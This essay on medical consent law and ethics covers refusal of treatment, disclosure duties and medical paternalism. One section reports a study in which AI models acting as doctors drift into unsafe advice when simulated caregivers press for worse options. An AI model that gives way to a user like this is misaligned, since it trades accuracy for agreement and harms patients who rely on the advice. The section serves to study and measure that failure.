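A doctor recommends treatment and explains what is likely to happen without it, but the patient refuses. The law presumes that the patient has capacity, so a hospital that disputes this must prove its case on the balance of probabilities. While there is real doubt about her capacity, doctors may give the care they think is in her best interests. Once it is clear that she has capacity, they "may not lawfully do more than attempt to persuade her", as the Court of Appeal said in *Re MB* (1997). They can explain again, bring in a colleague and tell her she is making a mistake. If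 she still refuses, treating her is a battery and may be a crime, even if it saves her life.

No step in this sequence requires anyone to decide whether the doctor's advice was good. The courts in the English cases mostly assumed it was.

### When a refusal does not count

English judges often quote a statement of the right to refuse treatment from a case in which the court did not uphold the patient's refusal. Miss T, aged about 20, was 34 weeks pregnant when she was in a road accident in July 1992. She developed pneumonia, and the hospital gave her pethidine, a narcotic painkiller. Her mother was a fervent Jehovah's Witness, and that faith forbids blood transfusions. Her father rejected the faith, and Miss T had never joined it. After some time alone with her mother, she told a nurse that she did not want a transfusion, though nobody had proposed one.

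She repeated this before a caesarean that night. A doctor told her that other fluids could be used instead, though they carried oxygen less well, and that patients did not often need blood after a caesarean. She signed a refusal form that no one had read to her or explained. The baby was stillborn, and an abscess formed in her lung. By the time the intensive care consultant wanted to give her blood, she was sedated on a ventilator.

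In *Re T* (1992), Lord Donaldson said in the Court of Appeal that an adult with capacity has an absolute right to refuse treatment, whether the reasons are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent". The court still allowed Miss T's transfusion. The trial judge had found that she could decide for herself but that her refusal did not cover the emergency that later arose, according to The Independent's *Law report decision on treatment did not cover emergency*. The appeal judges also decided that her mother had coerced her, according to *Re T*, a case summary from Hong Kong Polytechnic University. The Independent reported that doctors would now have to check that a refusal was genuine, informed and free of undue influence.

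All of these checks concern whether the decision was really the patient's and what it covered. If Miss T had been a committed Jehovah's Witness who understood that she might die, the doctors would have had to withhold the blood.

In *Re MB*, panic kept a patient from going through with a caesarean she wanted. Miss MB was about 23 and at full term, and her baby was lying feet first. Her obstetrician put the risk to the baby at 50%, though she was in little physical danger herself. She signed the consent form but was terrified of needles. She then agreed to gas through a mask, but on the operating table she saw the mask and pushed it away. A judge authorized the operation at 9.55 that evening. The Court of Appeal began hearing her appeal at 11 and dismissed it at about 1 a.m. The next morning she signed another form and cooperated, and the obstetrician delivered a healthy boy.

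The Court of Appeal accepted that fear of an operation can be a rational reason to refuse it. But a psychiatrist had testified that when Miss MB panicked, she could think only of the needle or mask and could not weigh anything against it. The judges concluded that she had temporarily lost capacity. Overriding her refusal is fairly easy to justify, because she wanted the caesarean and her phobia was stopping her from having it.

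The same judgment describes a less comfortable case, in which a woman in labour at a Rochdale hospital said she would rather die than have another caesarean. Her obstetrician thought she was fully competent. The judge, who had to decide within the hour, reasoned that a patient who could talk like that about her own death could not be weighing the decision properly. The Court of Appeal questioned whether he had any evidence for this. If refusing life-saving treatment were enough to show that a patient lacked capacity, no patient could ever exercise the right to refuse it.

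### A forced caesarean

A year later, the judges directly criticized that reasoning in the case of S, a 28-year-old veterinary nurse. She was 36 weeks pregnant and had severe pre-eclampsia, a condition that raises the mother's blood pressure and can kill her and the baby. Doctors told her she needed an early delivery, but she wanted a natural birth and said that nature should take its course. A social worker, supported by two doctors, had her detained under the Mental Health Act for assessment.

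S wrote that she understood the medical terms and the danger, that she had always held these views, and that she saw death "as a natural and inevitable end point to certain conditions". One of the two doctors, a psychiatrist, recorded that her capacity seemed intact.

The hospital went to a judge that lunchtime without telling S or her solicitor. Its barrister wrongly said that she had been in labour for 24 hours, and did not pass on the psychiatrist's opinion. The judge authorized a caesarean. S decided that struggling would be undignified, so she lay still while staff sedated her. Later they asked her again to sign a consent form. She refused, but they operated anyway and delivered a girl.

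The Court of Appeal ruled on the hospital's actions in *Regina on application of S v. Louize Collins and Ors* (1998), which lawyers usually call *St George's v S*. It held that the operation was a trespass to the person, according to *Trust guilty of abuse of power*, an article by the British maternity campaign group AIMS. S won the right to sue the hospital, the mental health trust and the social worker, as Burrell (1998) reported in *Mothers win the right to refuse Caesareans*.

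The doctors were very probably right about the danger, and mother and baby both survived. The court accepted that the social worker and doctors had sincerely wanted to help. But it described as "prohibited reasoning" the inference that a patient must be mentally ill because no normal expectant mother would make her choice. The judges answered that she might be perfectly rational. They also quoted an earlier ruling that Parliament should not be presumed to permit forced treatment merely because others, "however professionally competent", believe it to be in a person's best interests, "however sincerely and however correctly". The word "correctly" means that a doctor cannot justify forced treatment by proving that it was in the patient's best interests.

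The case was harder because the refusal also put the foetus at risk. The Court of Appeal said that a 36-week foetus is "not nothing", and that a woman who refuses treatment it needs is not refusing only for herself. It still held that the foetus is not a separate person in law and that its needs do not prevail over her rights. Someone who thinks this undervalues the foetus could still accept a patient's right to refuse treatment when only the patient's own life is at stake.

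### Giving a good prognosis no weight

Many people thought C's reasons for refusing treatment were bad. In September 2015, after breast cancer, a broken relationship and the loss of her business and home, she took sixty paracetamol tablets with champagne. She survived, but the overdose damaged her liver and kidneys, and she needed dialysis three times a week. By November a liver specialist estimated an 85–95% chance that her kidneys would recover, though he thought recovery unlikely if it had not happened within three months. She refused dialysis, although without it she would probably die within five to ten days.

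C said that the treatment was painful and exhausting and that she feared spending her life on dialysis. She also did not want to grow old, be poor or lose her "sparkle". Two psychiatrists concluded that she could not use or weigh the good prognosis and therefore lacked capacity. Her daughters disagreed, saying that she had thought it through and that the decision was entirely in character.

In *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v. C and V* (2015), the Court of Protection, which hears cases about people who may lack capacity, ruled for C. Mr Justice MacDonald noted that her doctors had not been uniformly optimistic. The day before one of her refusals, a doctor had told her that no one could predict how long recovery would take or how complete it would be. C had also said, "I know that I could get better", and that she didn't want it. The judge concluded that she had weighed the prognosis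 and given it no weight, which a person with capacity may do. He thought one psychiatrist had set the test too high by looking for a "balanced, nuanced" position.

MacDonald called the evidence finely balanced, and another judge might reasonably have agreed with the psychiatrists, especially so soon after a suicide attempt. But the disagreement was about whether C had the mental capacity to decide. Nobody suggested that she could predict her kidney function as well as the specialists could. MacDonald said that C's doctors could keep trying to persuade her. C had died by April 2016, according to *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C and Another*, an online case note.

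California judges had faced a similar question about a patient's motives in the 1980s. Elizabeth Bouvia was 28, with severe cerebral palsy, painful arthritis and almost no movement. She weighed 65 to 70 pounds and stopped eating when she felt she could not swallow more without vomiting. She had tried to starve herself in another hospital three years earlier, so the staff feared her weight would become life-threatening. They put a feeding tube through her nose against her written instructions. According to *Health Law* (2005), a case summary in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, the trial court left the tube in, partly because it thought her motive was to die and that removing the tube would amount to helping her commit suicide.

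In *Bouvia v. Superior Court* (1986), the California Court of Appeal ordered the removal of Bouvia's feeding tube. Her lawyers had argued that her weight loss was not dangerous. The judges accepted the trial court's finding that it was dangerous, but called the point "immaterial" because she could refuse the tube either way. They wrote that her right to refuse "is not merely one vote subject to being overridden by medical opinion".

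### What Ms B's doctors knew

Ms B was a 43-year-old manager in hospital social work. A bleed in her spinal cord in February 2001 paralysed her from the neck down and left her dependent on a ventilator. That spring she began asking doctors to switch it off. Two psychiatrists found that she had capacity and then changed their minds. In August an independent psychiatrist found that she had capacity, and from then on the hospital treated her as competent but kept the ventilator running.

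Ms B's doctors had cared for her for months and liked her. One told the court she felt Ms B was asking to be killed. The doctors instead offered "one-way weaning", gradually reducing the ventilator's support and not restoring it if she failed to breathe. Ms B refused because she would die slowly and without painkillers.

The questions in *Ms B v An NHS Hospital Trust* (2002), the High Court's decision can be separated like this:

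| Question | Who was best placed to answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Could she learn to breathe unaided? | Doctors | Less than a 1% chance |
| How long would death take? | Doctors | A few hours after switching off, or about three weeks with weaning |
| What could rehabilitation offer? | Spinal specialists | Technology, more independence and perhaps life outside hospital, but no physical recovery |
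| How do other paralysed patients come to feel? | Spinal specialists | Most come to value their lives |
| Was that life acceptable to her? | Ms B | No |

Ms B had researched her condition and did not claim to know more medicine than her doctors. She agreed that rehabilitation would improve her life, but said the improvement was not "sufficient for me to want to pursue it". More medical evidence could not show that she was wrong about that. Tom Sensky, a psychiatrist who examined her for the court, thought her doctors should have started from her competence rather than her decision. He said doctors can deal with a patient's lack of information, but a clash of values needs a different approach.

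Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, who had also given the judgment in *Re MB*, said the case was "not about the best interests of the patient but about her mental capacity". She found that Ms B had capacity and that the hospital trust had been treating her unlawfully since August. She added that doctors who feel unable to carry out a competent patient's refusal must find others who will. Another hospital had already offered Ms B a bed. Doctors there later withdrew the ventilator at her request, and she died.

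### The patients who would have changed their minds

The specialists' knowledge of how other patients come to feel is harder to dismiss as merely medical. A spinal surgeon, whom the judgment calls Mr G, testified that he knew of patients who had asked to be allowed to die in the period soon after their injuries and were later grateful that their requests had been refused. He had published research on this in the *British Medical Journal* in 1985. He thought Ms B could not give an informed refusal until she had experienced rehabilitation and life in the community, which might take two years. If he was right about patients like her, honouring their refusals means that some people die who would later have been glad to be alive, and their doctors may be better able than they are to predict this.

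His evidence was weaker for Ms B than it sounds, because his study included no one who still needed a ventilator on going home. He did say that, in his experience, most patients who need one take a positive view of life. Patients treated by force are not always grateful. S woke up furious, complained of assault and at first rejected her daughter, though the two later bonded.

Suppose that nine out of ten patients who refused a treatment would later have been glad to receive it. Honouring every refusal would then deprive nine people of lives they would have valued, in order to spare one person a life she would never have accepted. The English judges did not claim that letting patients refuse produced better outcomes overall. In *Re MB* they noted that some women who refused caesareans were pleased with the result afterwards, but called this "not a strictly relevant consideration". They accepted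 that babies would die or suffer serious disability and that mothers might regret it. The alternative, they said, was "an unwarranted invasion of the right of the woman to make the decision". This reasoning is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks that preventing such regret matters more than the right to decide.

The High Court gave Mr G a more practical answer, which was that people often have to make grave medical decisions without having experienced the results. If Ms B had to try rehabilitation before she could validly refuse it, she would have no right to refuse it. She also feared that once she was in a rehabilitation unit, it would be extremely difficult to have the ventilator withdrawn.

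In *St George's v S*, the judges relied instead on an older warning against making "even minor concessions" on personal liberty. They imagined a future in which a very minor procedure on one adult could save a stranger's life, and said compelling it would extinguish the principle of autonomy. This argument is less convincing as a reply to the concern that patients may regret refusing treatment, because Parliament could require a short delay before newly paralysed patients refuse a ventilator without forcing anyone to donate bone marrow.

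The existing rules give some protection against regret. *Re T* requires more capacity for a more serious decision, and doctors are the people who can say how serious it is. Their knowledge therefore affects how closely others examine a refusal, though it doesn't give them the decision. A patient can also change her mind while she is alive and able to say so. Ms B had been asking for treatment to stop for about a year when Butler-Sloss told her that her earlier decision did not bind her and that, if she reconsidered, she would have a lot to offer.

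## The decisions that stay with the doctor

Although Ms B could make her doctors stop treating her, no patient in England can make doctors start a treatment they think useless. Patients make the final decision about whether to accept treatment, but doctors control much of what comes before it.

Judge Robinson made the basic distinction in *Canterbury* when he wrote that "medical facts are for medical experts". The D.C. Circuit explained that these facts normally include the risks of treatment, the cause of the injury, and what would happen without treatment. They also normally include whether there was an emergency or whether the truth would have harmed the patient, if the defendant relies on either claim. The significance of a risk is not one of these facts, and any witness can testify that nobody mentioned the risk.

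The doctor makes the first judgement about what to tell the patient, since usually nobody else in the room can identify the dangers and choose which ones are worth mentioning. Robinson thought doctors could do this reasonably well, because they know how patients tend to react and can learn about the one in front of them. If the patient sues, a jury may still find that the doctor judged badly.

This division works best when everyone agrees on what the options are. In a later case from Scotland, they did not.

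### Four treatments out of ten

Neil McCulloch was 39 when he went into Forth Valley Royal Hospital on 23 March 2012 with chest pains, nausea and vomiting. Dr Labinjoh, a consultant cardiologist, reviewed a scan of his heart and thought his symptoms did not fit a typical case of pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. He improved and went home on antibiotics, but returned within days with more chest pain. When Labinjoh saw him on 3 April, he looked much better and said he had no pain. She saw no reason to prescribe an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen, and did not discuss one with him. He went home on 6 April and died of a cardiac arrest the next day, according to the UK Supreme Court's summary of the case. The recorded cause of death was pericarditis, with fluid around the heart.

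His family said that Labinjoh should have told him about the drugs, and that he would have taken them and lived. Some responsible doctors would have prescribed them, but others agreed with her that the drugs were not appropriate for a man with no pain and no clear diagnosis. *Montgomery* had required doctors to tell patients about any "reasonable" alternative treatment, but not settled who decides which alternatives are reasonable.

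In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), all five justices held that the Bolam test governs which treatment options a doctor must discuss with a patient. A doctor may leave out a treatment if a responsible body of medical opinion would do the same. The court had rejected that test for risk disclosure eight years earlier, and judges now decided which risks a doctor must disclose by asking what would matter to a patient in that position. The family's lawyers had wanted judges to decide on treatment options in the same way. They argued that a doctor's opinion of what is "clinically suitable" contains a value judgement the patient may not share.

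The justices gave the example of a patient whose condition has ten possible treatments, each supported by some responsible doctors. The patient's own doctor thinks only four of them are reasonable for this patient, and a responsible body of medical opinion supports her view. She must tell the patient about all four, not just the one she prefers, and explain their advantages, disadvantages and material risks. She must do the same for having no treatment, if that is also reasonable. She need not mention the other six.

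Their main reason was that choosing suitable treatments takes the same kind of skill as identifying risks. They also worried about forcing doctors to describe treatments they thought wrong for the patient. An earlier Scottish judge had given the example of a common drug that is dangerous for someone with another condition, perhaps because it reacts with the medicine they already take. Doctors who could not predict which treatments a court would later call reasonable might list every option to be safe, and a long list of bad options might confuse patients.

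These are good reasons to leave out the dangerous drug, but they are less convincing when the doctor knows that respectable colleagues would prescribe the treatment. The justices considered that situation and still found no duty to mention the treatment, because such a duty would complicate the law and put the doctor in the same conflict. Yet a doctor can say "I wouldn't give you this, but some cardiologists would" in a few seconds, and the patient can then ask one of them.

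The UK Supreme Court said that its ruling was consistent with *Montgomery*, since no responsible body of doctors had denied that a caesarean was a reasonable alternative. That is true, but it makes part of Montgomery's protection depend on what obstetricians happened to think. If a respectable group of them had considered caesareans unsuitable for women like her, McLellan would still have had to warn her about shoulder dystocia, but perhaps not to mention the caesarean that would have avoided it.

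The British Medical Association had raised the possibility that doctors could narrow the reasonable options further, mentioning fewer of them to a patient who seemed uninterested. The justices refused to give doctors this power and said that patients should hear about all the reasonable options unless they ask for less.

### Refusing and demanding

Oliver Burke feared that a doctor would decide his life was no longer worth living and let him die of thirst, which was almost the opposite of what Ms B had feared. He was 45 and used a wheelchair because of a degenerative brain condition. He would eventually lose the ability to swallow and need food and water through a tube, but would probably stay aware until shortly before he died. The General Medical Council's guidance made the consultant or general practitioner responsible for deciding whether to withdraw life-prolonging treatment, "taking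 account of" the patient's views.

A High Court judge sided with Burke, reasoning that if a competent patient decides he needs tube feeding, that settles whether it is in his best interests, and his doctor must provide it or find another who will. In *Burke, R (on the application of) v General Medical Council & Ors* (2005), the Court of Appeal set aside that ruling. It accepted that a patient's right to refuse treatment is paramount, but said that this does not create a general right to demand treatment.

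The judges endorsed a sequence that the General Medical Council had proposed. The doctor decides which treatments would benefit the patient overall, offers those, and explains their risks. The patient may accept one or refuse them all, even for irrational reasons. If he asks for a different treatment, the doctor should discuss it and offer to arrange a second opinion, but does not have to provide the treatment. The court acknowledged that this gives the patient little right to choose between treatments, since he can receive only what the doctor is prepared to give and he is prepared to accept.

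Burke still got the protection he wanted. Once a hospital accepts a patient, its staff must take reasonable steps to keep him alive, and his wish to live "will merely underscore that duty". A doctor who deliberately ended his life by stopping the feeding against his wishes would have no defence to a murder charge. The Judicial Communications Office's *Judgment Summary* (2005), issued on the day of the decision, stressed that Burke had not lost, even though the General Medical Council had won its appeal. The judges foresaw only one possible conflict between Burke and his doctors. Tube feeding can hasten death in the last stage of life, and a doctor could then refuse to provide it even if the patient still wanted it.

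There is a sensible reason to treat refusals and demands differently. Other people can respect a refusal just by leaving the patient's body alone, but meeting a demand requires someone to act, possibly against their own judgement of what is safe.

But the McCulloch family's complaint about hidden value judgements applies here too. The Disability Rights Commission told the court about Jane Campbell, who is severely disabled by spinal muscular atrophy and caught pneumonia in 2003. Two consultants were inclined to think she would not want a ventilator if she needed one to survive. Her husband changed their minds with a photograph of her receiving her degree, though it gave them no information about her lungs.

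### Boiled sweets

JJ, a prisoner in Liverpool, wanted boiled sweets. A rare genetic condition had left him without teeth and unable to move anything but one finger. He lay on his back all day, and staff from a company called Spectrum had to put all his food into his mouth. In 2021 a speech and language therapist found him at high risk of choking and recommended soft food only. Everyone agreed that he had the capacity to accept the danger. He had eaten sweets for years, and none of his four recorded choking episodes was known to involve one. When Spectrum stopped giving him sweets, he refused all food in protest and lived almost entirely on fluids and nutritional drinks.

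Patients may choose an option that their doctor considers "positively ill advised", but only from among those on offer. In *R (On the Application of JJ) v Spectrum Community Health CIC* (2023), JJ's barrister argued that a patient could require treatment that doctors had ruled out. He relied on the case of Ms B, in which the court upheld her right to have her ventilator switched off, although her doctors had not wanted to do it. The Court of Appeal replied that Ms B had ended a treatment, while JJ was asking for one, since feeding a man who can't feed himself counts as medical care.

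The judges also considered the carers who would feed JJ. He had signed a document refusing resuscitation, so a carer who gave him a sweet might have had to watch him choke to death. The regulations require providers to give care safely, and the patient's consent is no defence to breaking them. The court thought prosecution was a realistic possibility, even for manslaughter, and that an inquest would be certain if JJ died. Human rights law protected JJ's choice of food but allows interference to protect health or the rights of others, and the judges found that both reasons applied.

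JJ called eating what he wanted "my last shred of humanity and dignity". The Court of Appeal accepted that in other medical circumstances the balance might favour the patient. The result is hard on JJ, because a man who could feed himself could take the same risk without anyone's help. But if JJ had won, the law would have made his carers give him food that they reasonably feared would kill him.

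### What the patient would have chosen

A patient whose doctor wrongly kept quiet about a risk must prove more to win damages. Under *Canterbury*, the patient must show that the risk happened and caused harm, and that a warning would have been enough to change the decision. Mrs Duce, whose case the justices discussed in *McCulloch*, would have failed on the last point alone, because the trial judge found that she would have had her operation even if warned.

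Nobody can observe what a patient would have done. Robinson thought the patient's own testimony about it was hardly more than a guess by someone who already knew how badly things had turned out. If the outcome depended on whether the jury believed that testimony, the doctor would be at the mercy of "the patient's hindsight and bitterness". Robinson therefore asked what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided, and treated the patient's testimony as relevant but not decisive.

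This is hard to reconcile with the rest of Robinson's opinion, which lets patients decide "for any reason that appeals" to them. Suppose the doctor in the Singaporean example knows that his patient has a horror of dry skin but replaces his knee without warning him of the risk, and his skin dries out. The patient would have refused if warned, but a prudent person would have taken the new knee. Under Canterbury's test he would therefore probably get no compensation for losing the chance to refuse, even though the law would have respected his refusal.

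So the objective test undercuts the autonomy it is supposed to serve, though the damage is limited. The test affects compensation, not the right to refuse treatment, and most patients have ordinary reasons that a prudent person would share. Robinson was right to worry about hindsight, but courts weigh the evidence of self-interested witnesses all the time and can look for other evidence of what a patient wanted.

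The UK Supreme Court did this in *Montgomery*. The trial judge had doubted Nadine Montgomery's evidence, partly because of hindsight, and had found that she would not have chosen a caesarean. He had asked how she would have reacted to the tiny risk of grave injury to her baby. The justices instead asked what she would have done if her doctor, McLellan, had explained shoulder dystocia and the alternative without pressing her to accept a recommendation. McLellan, whom the trial judge had found credible, had said that Montgomery would have asked for a caesarean. The justices relied chiefly on this evidence, which few patients will have from their own doctor.

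Miss Chester, a travel journalist, had suffered from back pain for years and was reluctant to have surgery. Fari Afshar, a neurosurgeon, recommended removing three discs but did not warn her of a 1–2% risk of serious nerve damage. He operated skilfully on 21 November 1994, three days after they first met, but the damage occurred. The trial judge found that if she had been warned, she would have taken time to consult others. He could not say whether she would eventually have agreed to the operation, and if she had, the risk would have been the same.

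Chester won in the House of Lords by three votes to two (*Chester v. Afshar*, 2004). Lord Bingham, dissenting, said the timing of the operation was irrelevant to her injury. He compared the case to that of a passenger who has to postpone his voyage because his luggage goes astray, and so sails on the *Titanic*. He was on the ship because of the lost luggage, but nobody would blame the porter for the sinking. Bingham agreed that patients have an important right to be warned, but he did not think the law should enforce it with very large damages when the failure to warn had not been shown to leave the patient physically worse off.

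Lord Steyn, in the majority, pointed out that she would very probably have escaped injury if she had had the surgery on any later date, because the risk was only 1–2%. He also thought that consent is meant both to help patients avoid injuries they are not willing to risk and to respect their autonomy and dignity whatever the outcome. He conceded that her claim did not fit neatly within the usual principles of causation. A law report in The Law Society's Gazette (2004) described the result as a "narrow modification" of those principles to vindicate her right.

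Lawyers disagree about how unusual this was. In *Chester v. Afshar*, Khoury (2005) saw a court departing from orthodox rules to help a plaintiff it thought deserving. In *Risk disclosure causation and the role of Chester*, Robson and Swift call the decision "a very ordinary case" and blame much of the later confusion on lawyers who treat it as a special solution.

Bingham seems to be right about causation, since Afshar's silence did not expose the patient to any more danger than a later operation would have. But the majority has a good practical point. A patient who convinced the court that she would never have had the surgery would have won under the ordinary rules. It would be odd to award nothing to a patient who could not honestly say what she would have decided, when the surgeon's silence meant she never had to think about it.

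### When the doctor may stay silent

Cardozo had already excused surgeons who operate on an unconscious patient in an emergency. *Canterbury* also covers other patients who cannot consent. It adds that the threatened harm from not treating the patient must outweigh the harm the treatment might do, and that the doctor should try to get a relative's consent if there is time.

The therapeutic exception allows a doctor to withhold information that would itself seriously harm the patient's health. Robinson had in mind patients whom the news would make so ill or distraught that they could not decide rationally or would be harder to treat. He wanted tight limits, because otherwise the exception "might devour the disclosure rule itself". A doctor who fears only that a patient will refuse a treatment she needs must therefore still tell her.

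William Spence gave a reason of each kind for not mentioning the risk of paralysis. Only his fear that fright would spoil the operation could conceivably have justified silence, but there was no evidence that Jerry Canterbury was emotionally fragile, and Spence could have told Canterbury's mother. The doctor has the burden of producing evidence of fragility, which seems wise given how many doctors in 1961 thought it better to hide a cancer diagnosis from almost every patient.

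The justices in *Montgomery* kept the exception that lets doctors withhold information when disclosing it would be "seriously detrimental to the patient's health", and gave a similar warning against abusing it. McLellan could not rely on the exception. If she thought vaginal birth was the better option, she should have explained why.

When a patient says she would rather not hear about the risks, the doctor has to judge whether she means it, but the justices said that judgment takes no medical expertise. The doctor still needs her agreement to the operation itself. This exception to disclosure is easier to defend than the therapeutic exception because the patient, not the doctor, decides what she isn't told.

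### Deferring on the decision but not on the facts

Ms B's wish to die gave her doctors no reason to change their estimate of her chance of breathing unaided. An adviser can defer to a patient's decision without adopting the patient's view of the evidence. An adviser too eager to please may slant the facts to fit the person's choice, and the person then decides on bad information, which defeats the purpose of disclosure.

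In AI research, sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) tested for it in conversations where the user was not the patient. The researchers wrote 450 cases based on clinical guidelines and reference works, divided equally between elderly people, children and animals. Each case had a recommended course of care and a worse alternative. An AI model played the caregiver, such as a parent, adult child or pet owner, and the model under test played the doctor or vet for up to five replies.

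Each case kept the same medical facts across 13 versions of the caregiver's messages. The caregiver asked neutrally in one version, wanted the worse option in another, and wanted the recommended option in a third. In the other ten, the caregiver took on one of five personas, such as a person in distress or one who claims to know the patient best, each with and without a preference for the worse option. Another model then judged whether the advice would leave the patient clinically worse off. The table gives results for the six models tested on all three groups. The last two columns count only cases in which the model's first answer to a neutral question was appropriate.

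| Model | Appropriate first answer to a neutral question | Inappropriate by fifth reply, neutral caregiver | Inappropriate by fifth reply, caregiver wants worse option |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.4% | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.1% | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.9% | 15.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 88.0% | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 74.4% | 40.8% | 74.9% |

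Most of the models could usually identify the right answer, so lack of knowledge explains few of their failures. Failures became much more common when the caregiver persisted. Claude Sonnet 5 had failed in 7.1% of cases at its first reply to a caregiver who wanted the worse option, and in 42.0% after one follow-up. Without a stated preference, the personas added only 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points to the failure rate. But when a caregiver wanted the worse option and also stressed practical difficulties, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 33.9% to 65.2%. When the caregiver simply preferred the worse option, the judge rated 78.0–91.4% of failures, depending on the model, as potentially causing moderate or severe harm.

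The true effect may be smaller. Two medical trainees reviewed 60 of the conversations about elderly people and children. In their ratings of a matched subset, a preference for the worse option raised the failure rate by 20.0 and 16.7 points, compared with 46.7 points in the AI judge's ratings. The simulated caregivers also kept pressing for what they wanted, which real caregivers may not do.

The failures also differ in kind. In one conversation, Claude Sonnet 5 offered unnecessary acid-suppressing medicine for a baby who was spitting up but still stated its clinical objections, so it gave way more on the decision than on the facts. A doctor who did this could not justify it as respect for autonomy, because under *Burke* even a competent patient has no right to treatment the doctor thinks is not indicated, and the parent was not the patient.

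Mishra and colleagues also tested whether it mattered who was asking. In 112 of the cases about elderly people, either the patient or the patient's adult child asked for the same worse option. The preference raised the models' failure rate by 35.4 points when it came from the patient and 33.4 when it came from the child, a difference well within chance. An adviser might be expected to resist the child more firmly, because a competent patient may refuse good treatment for herself, but her child's dislike of it does not carry the same authority.

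Telling the models to put the patient's care first helped somewhat. In the children's cases, where caregivers had both a persona and a preference for the worse option, this instruction cut Claude Sonnet 5's failures from 56.7% to 42.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 40.1% to 32.4%. The models could also have asked what the patient wanted. When an adult child pressed for the worse option, the models asked or suggested checking in only 12.6% of the replies where their advice first went wrong and 17.5% of the final replies where their advice had stayed sound.

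## Who knows best what the patient values

The AI doctors in Mishra and colleagues' tests seldom asked what the patient wanted, so they lacked half of what the decision required. Choosing well between treatments takes both the doctor's knowledge of how likely each outcome is and the patient's knowledge of what each outcome would be worth to her. This argument is an attractive defence of informed consent because it does not challenge the doctor's expertise. Ms B, for example, did not have to dispute her doctors' prognosis to refuse the ventilator.

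John Stuart Mill made this argument about people in general in *On Liberty* (1859). Each person, he wrote, is "the person most interested in his own well-being" and has "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing those that can be possessed by anyone else". He argued that outsiders who interfere have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false, or true in general but wrong for the person in front of them. Brendan McCord quotes the main lines in *Brave New Nudge*, a Cosmos Institute essay on AI and choice.

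Mill's sentence is about motive as well as knowledge. A surgeon might understand a patient's priorities perfectly and still lean towards surgery because surgery is what he does. So even if an adviser knew a patient's mind better than she did, that would answer only part of Mill's argument.

The philosopher Alan Goldman applied the argument to doctors in *The Refutation of Medical Paternalism* (1980). A doctor who overrides patients for their own good has to assume that they value health and long life above all else. Goldman replied that most people routinely trade some health for work, pleasure or other things they care about. Even if a doctor knows which treatment adds the most years, that treatment may not be the best one for the patient. The UK Supreme Court later reasoned similarly in *Montgomery*.

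In *Generalization of Expertise* (1973), the medical ethicist Robert Veatch named the mistake of treating experts on the technical side of a question as experts on the value judgements that come with it. Both the experts and other people tend to make this mistake. A cardiologist can say how many months a drug is likely to add, but whether those months are worth the nausea is not a question about cardiology.

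The division is less clean than Goldman and Veatch suggest. "What the outcome is worth to the patient" covers both what living with it would be like and how much that matters to her. The spinal surgeon in Ms B's case could claim to know more than she did about living with paralysis, but not about how much such a life should matter to her.

### How well other people guess

*Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012) collects evidence that doctors can't reliably guess what their patients value. If they could, Veatch's mistake would do little harm. Doctors believed that 71% of patients with breast cancer would rate keeping their breast as a top priority, but only 7% did. Doctors also believed that 96% of patients considering chemotherapy would rate living as long as possible as a top priority, but 59% did. The chemotherapy figures support Goldman directly, because about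 two in five patients did not make long life a top priority.

These figures describe groups, so a doctor who badly misjudges how many patients care about keeping a breast could still learn, by talking to the next patient, that she does. Even a doctor who knew the 7% figure would be wrong about one patient in fourteen if he assumed that no patient cared. The comparison shows that doctors' first guesses are poor, but not how far conversation corrects them. Two of the three authors had financial ties to companies that make decision aids, the leaflets and tools that help patients compare treatments, though those ties don't explain a gap of 64 points.

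Doctors may not improve at judging what patients value, partly because nobody tells them when they are wrong. Mulley and colleagues imagine two women who have breast surgery they did not need. Linda, 58, had surgery because someone mixed up the biopsy results, and she never had cancer. The pathologist notices the error and the hospital opens an inquiry. Susan, 78, has cancer and heart failure. After her mastectomy she meets a friend who chose hormone therapy instead, expecting to die of something else first, and Susan realizes she would have chosen the same. No laboratory test could detect that error, and Susan says nothing, so her surgeon goes on believing that he understands women like her.

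Relatives don't predict a patient's choices very well either, even though they have known the patient longer than any doctor. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz and colleagues, 2006) combined 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations near the end of life, and a surrogate, someone who decides for a patient who no longer can, tried to predict their answers. Across 2,595 pairs and 19,526 paired answers, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

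That last result suggests that one good conversation may not fix the problem. But the situations were hypothetical and involved dying, and people may find their wishes about dying unusually hard to describe. Choices about a hip replacement might be easier to predict.

### A toy model

Patients have the opposite weakness, since they know their own priorities but often get the medicine wrong. A toy model shows how the two weaknesses trade off. Suppose that the best choice requires the decider to have the facts right and the patient's values right. Then

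chance of the best choice = chance of having the facts right × chance of having the values right.

Every input below is invented except the 0.68, which is Shalowitz and colleagues' figure for relatives and other surrogates. The model uses it for doctors, who usually know the patient less well.

| Who decides | Facts right | Values right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor who guesses the patient's values | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
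| Patient, after ordinary advice | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Machine that reads values as well as relatives do | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Machine at the break-even point | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Doctor who asks about values, then decides | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Patient, after better advice | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

The patient scores 11 points higher than a doctor who guesses what she values, even though she knows much less medicine. She would lose that advantage only if her chance of having the facts right fell below 0.68. That could happen, since Mulley and colleagues cite an American study in which nearly 90% of heart patients wrongly believed that a planned procedure would lower their risk of a heart attack.

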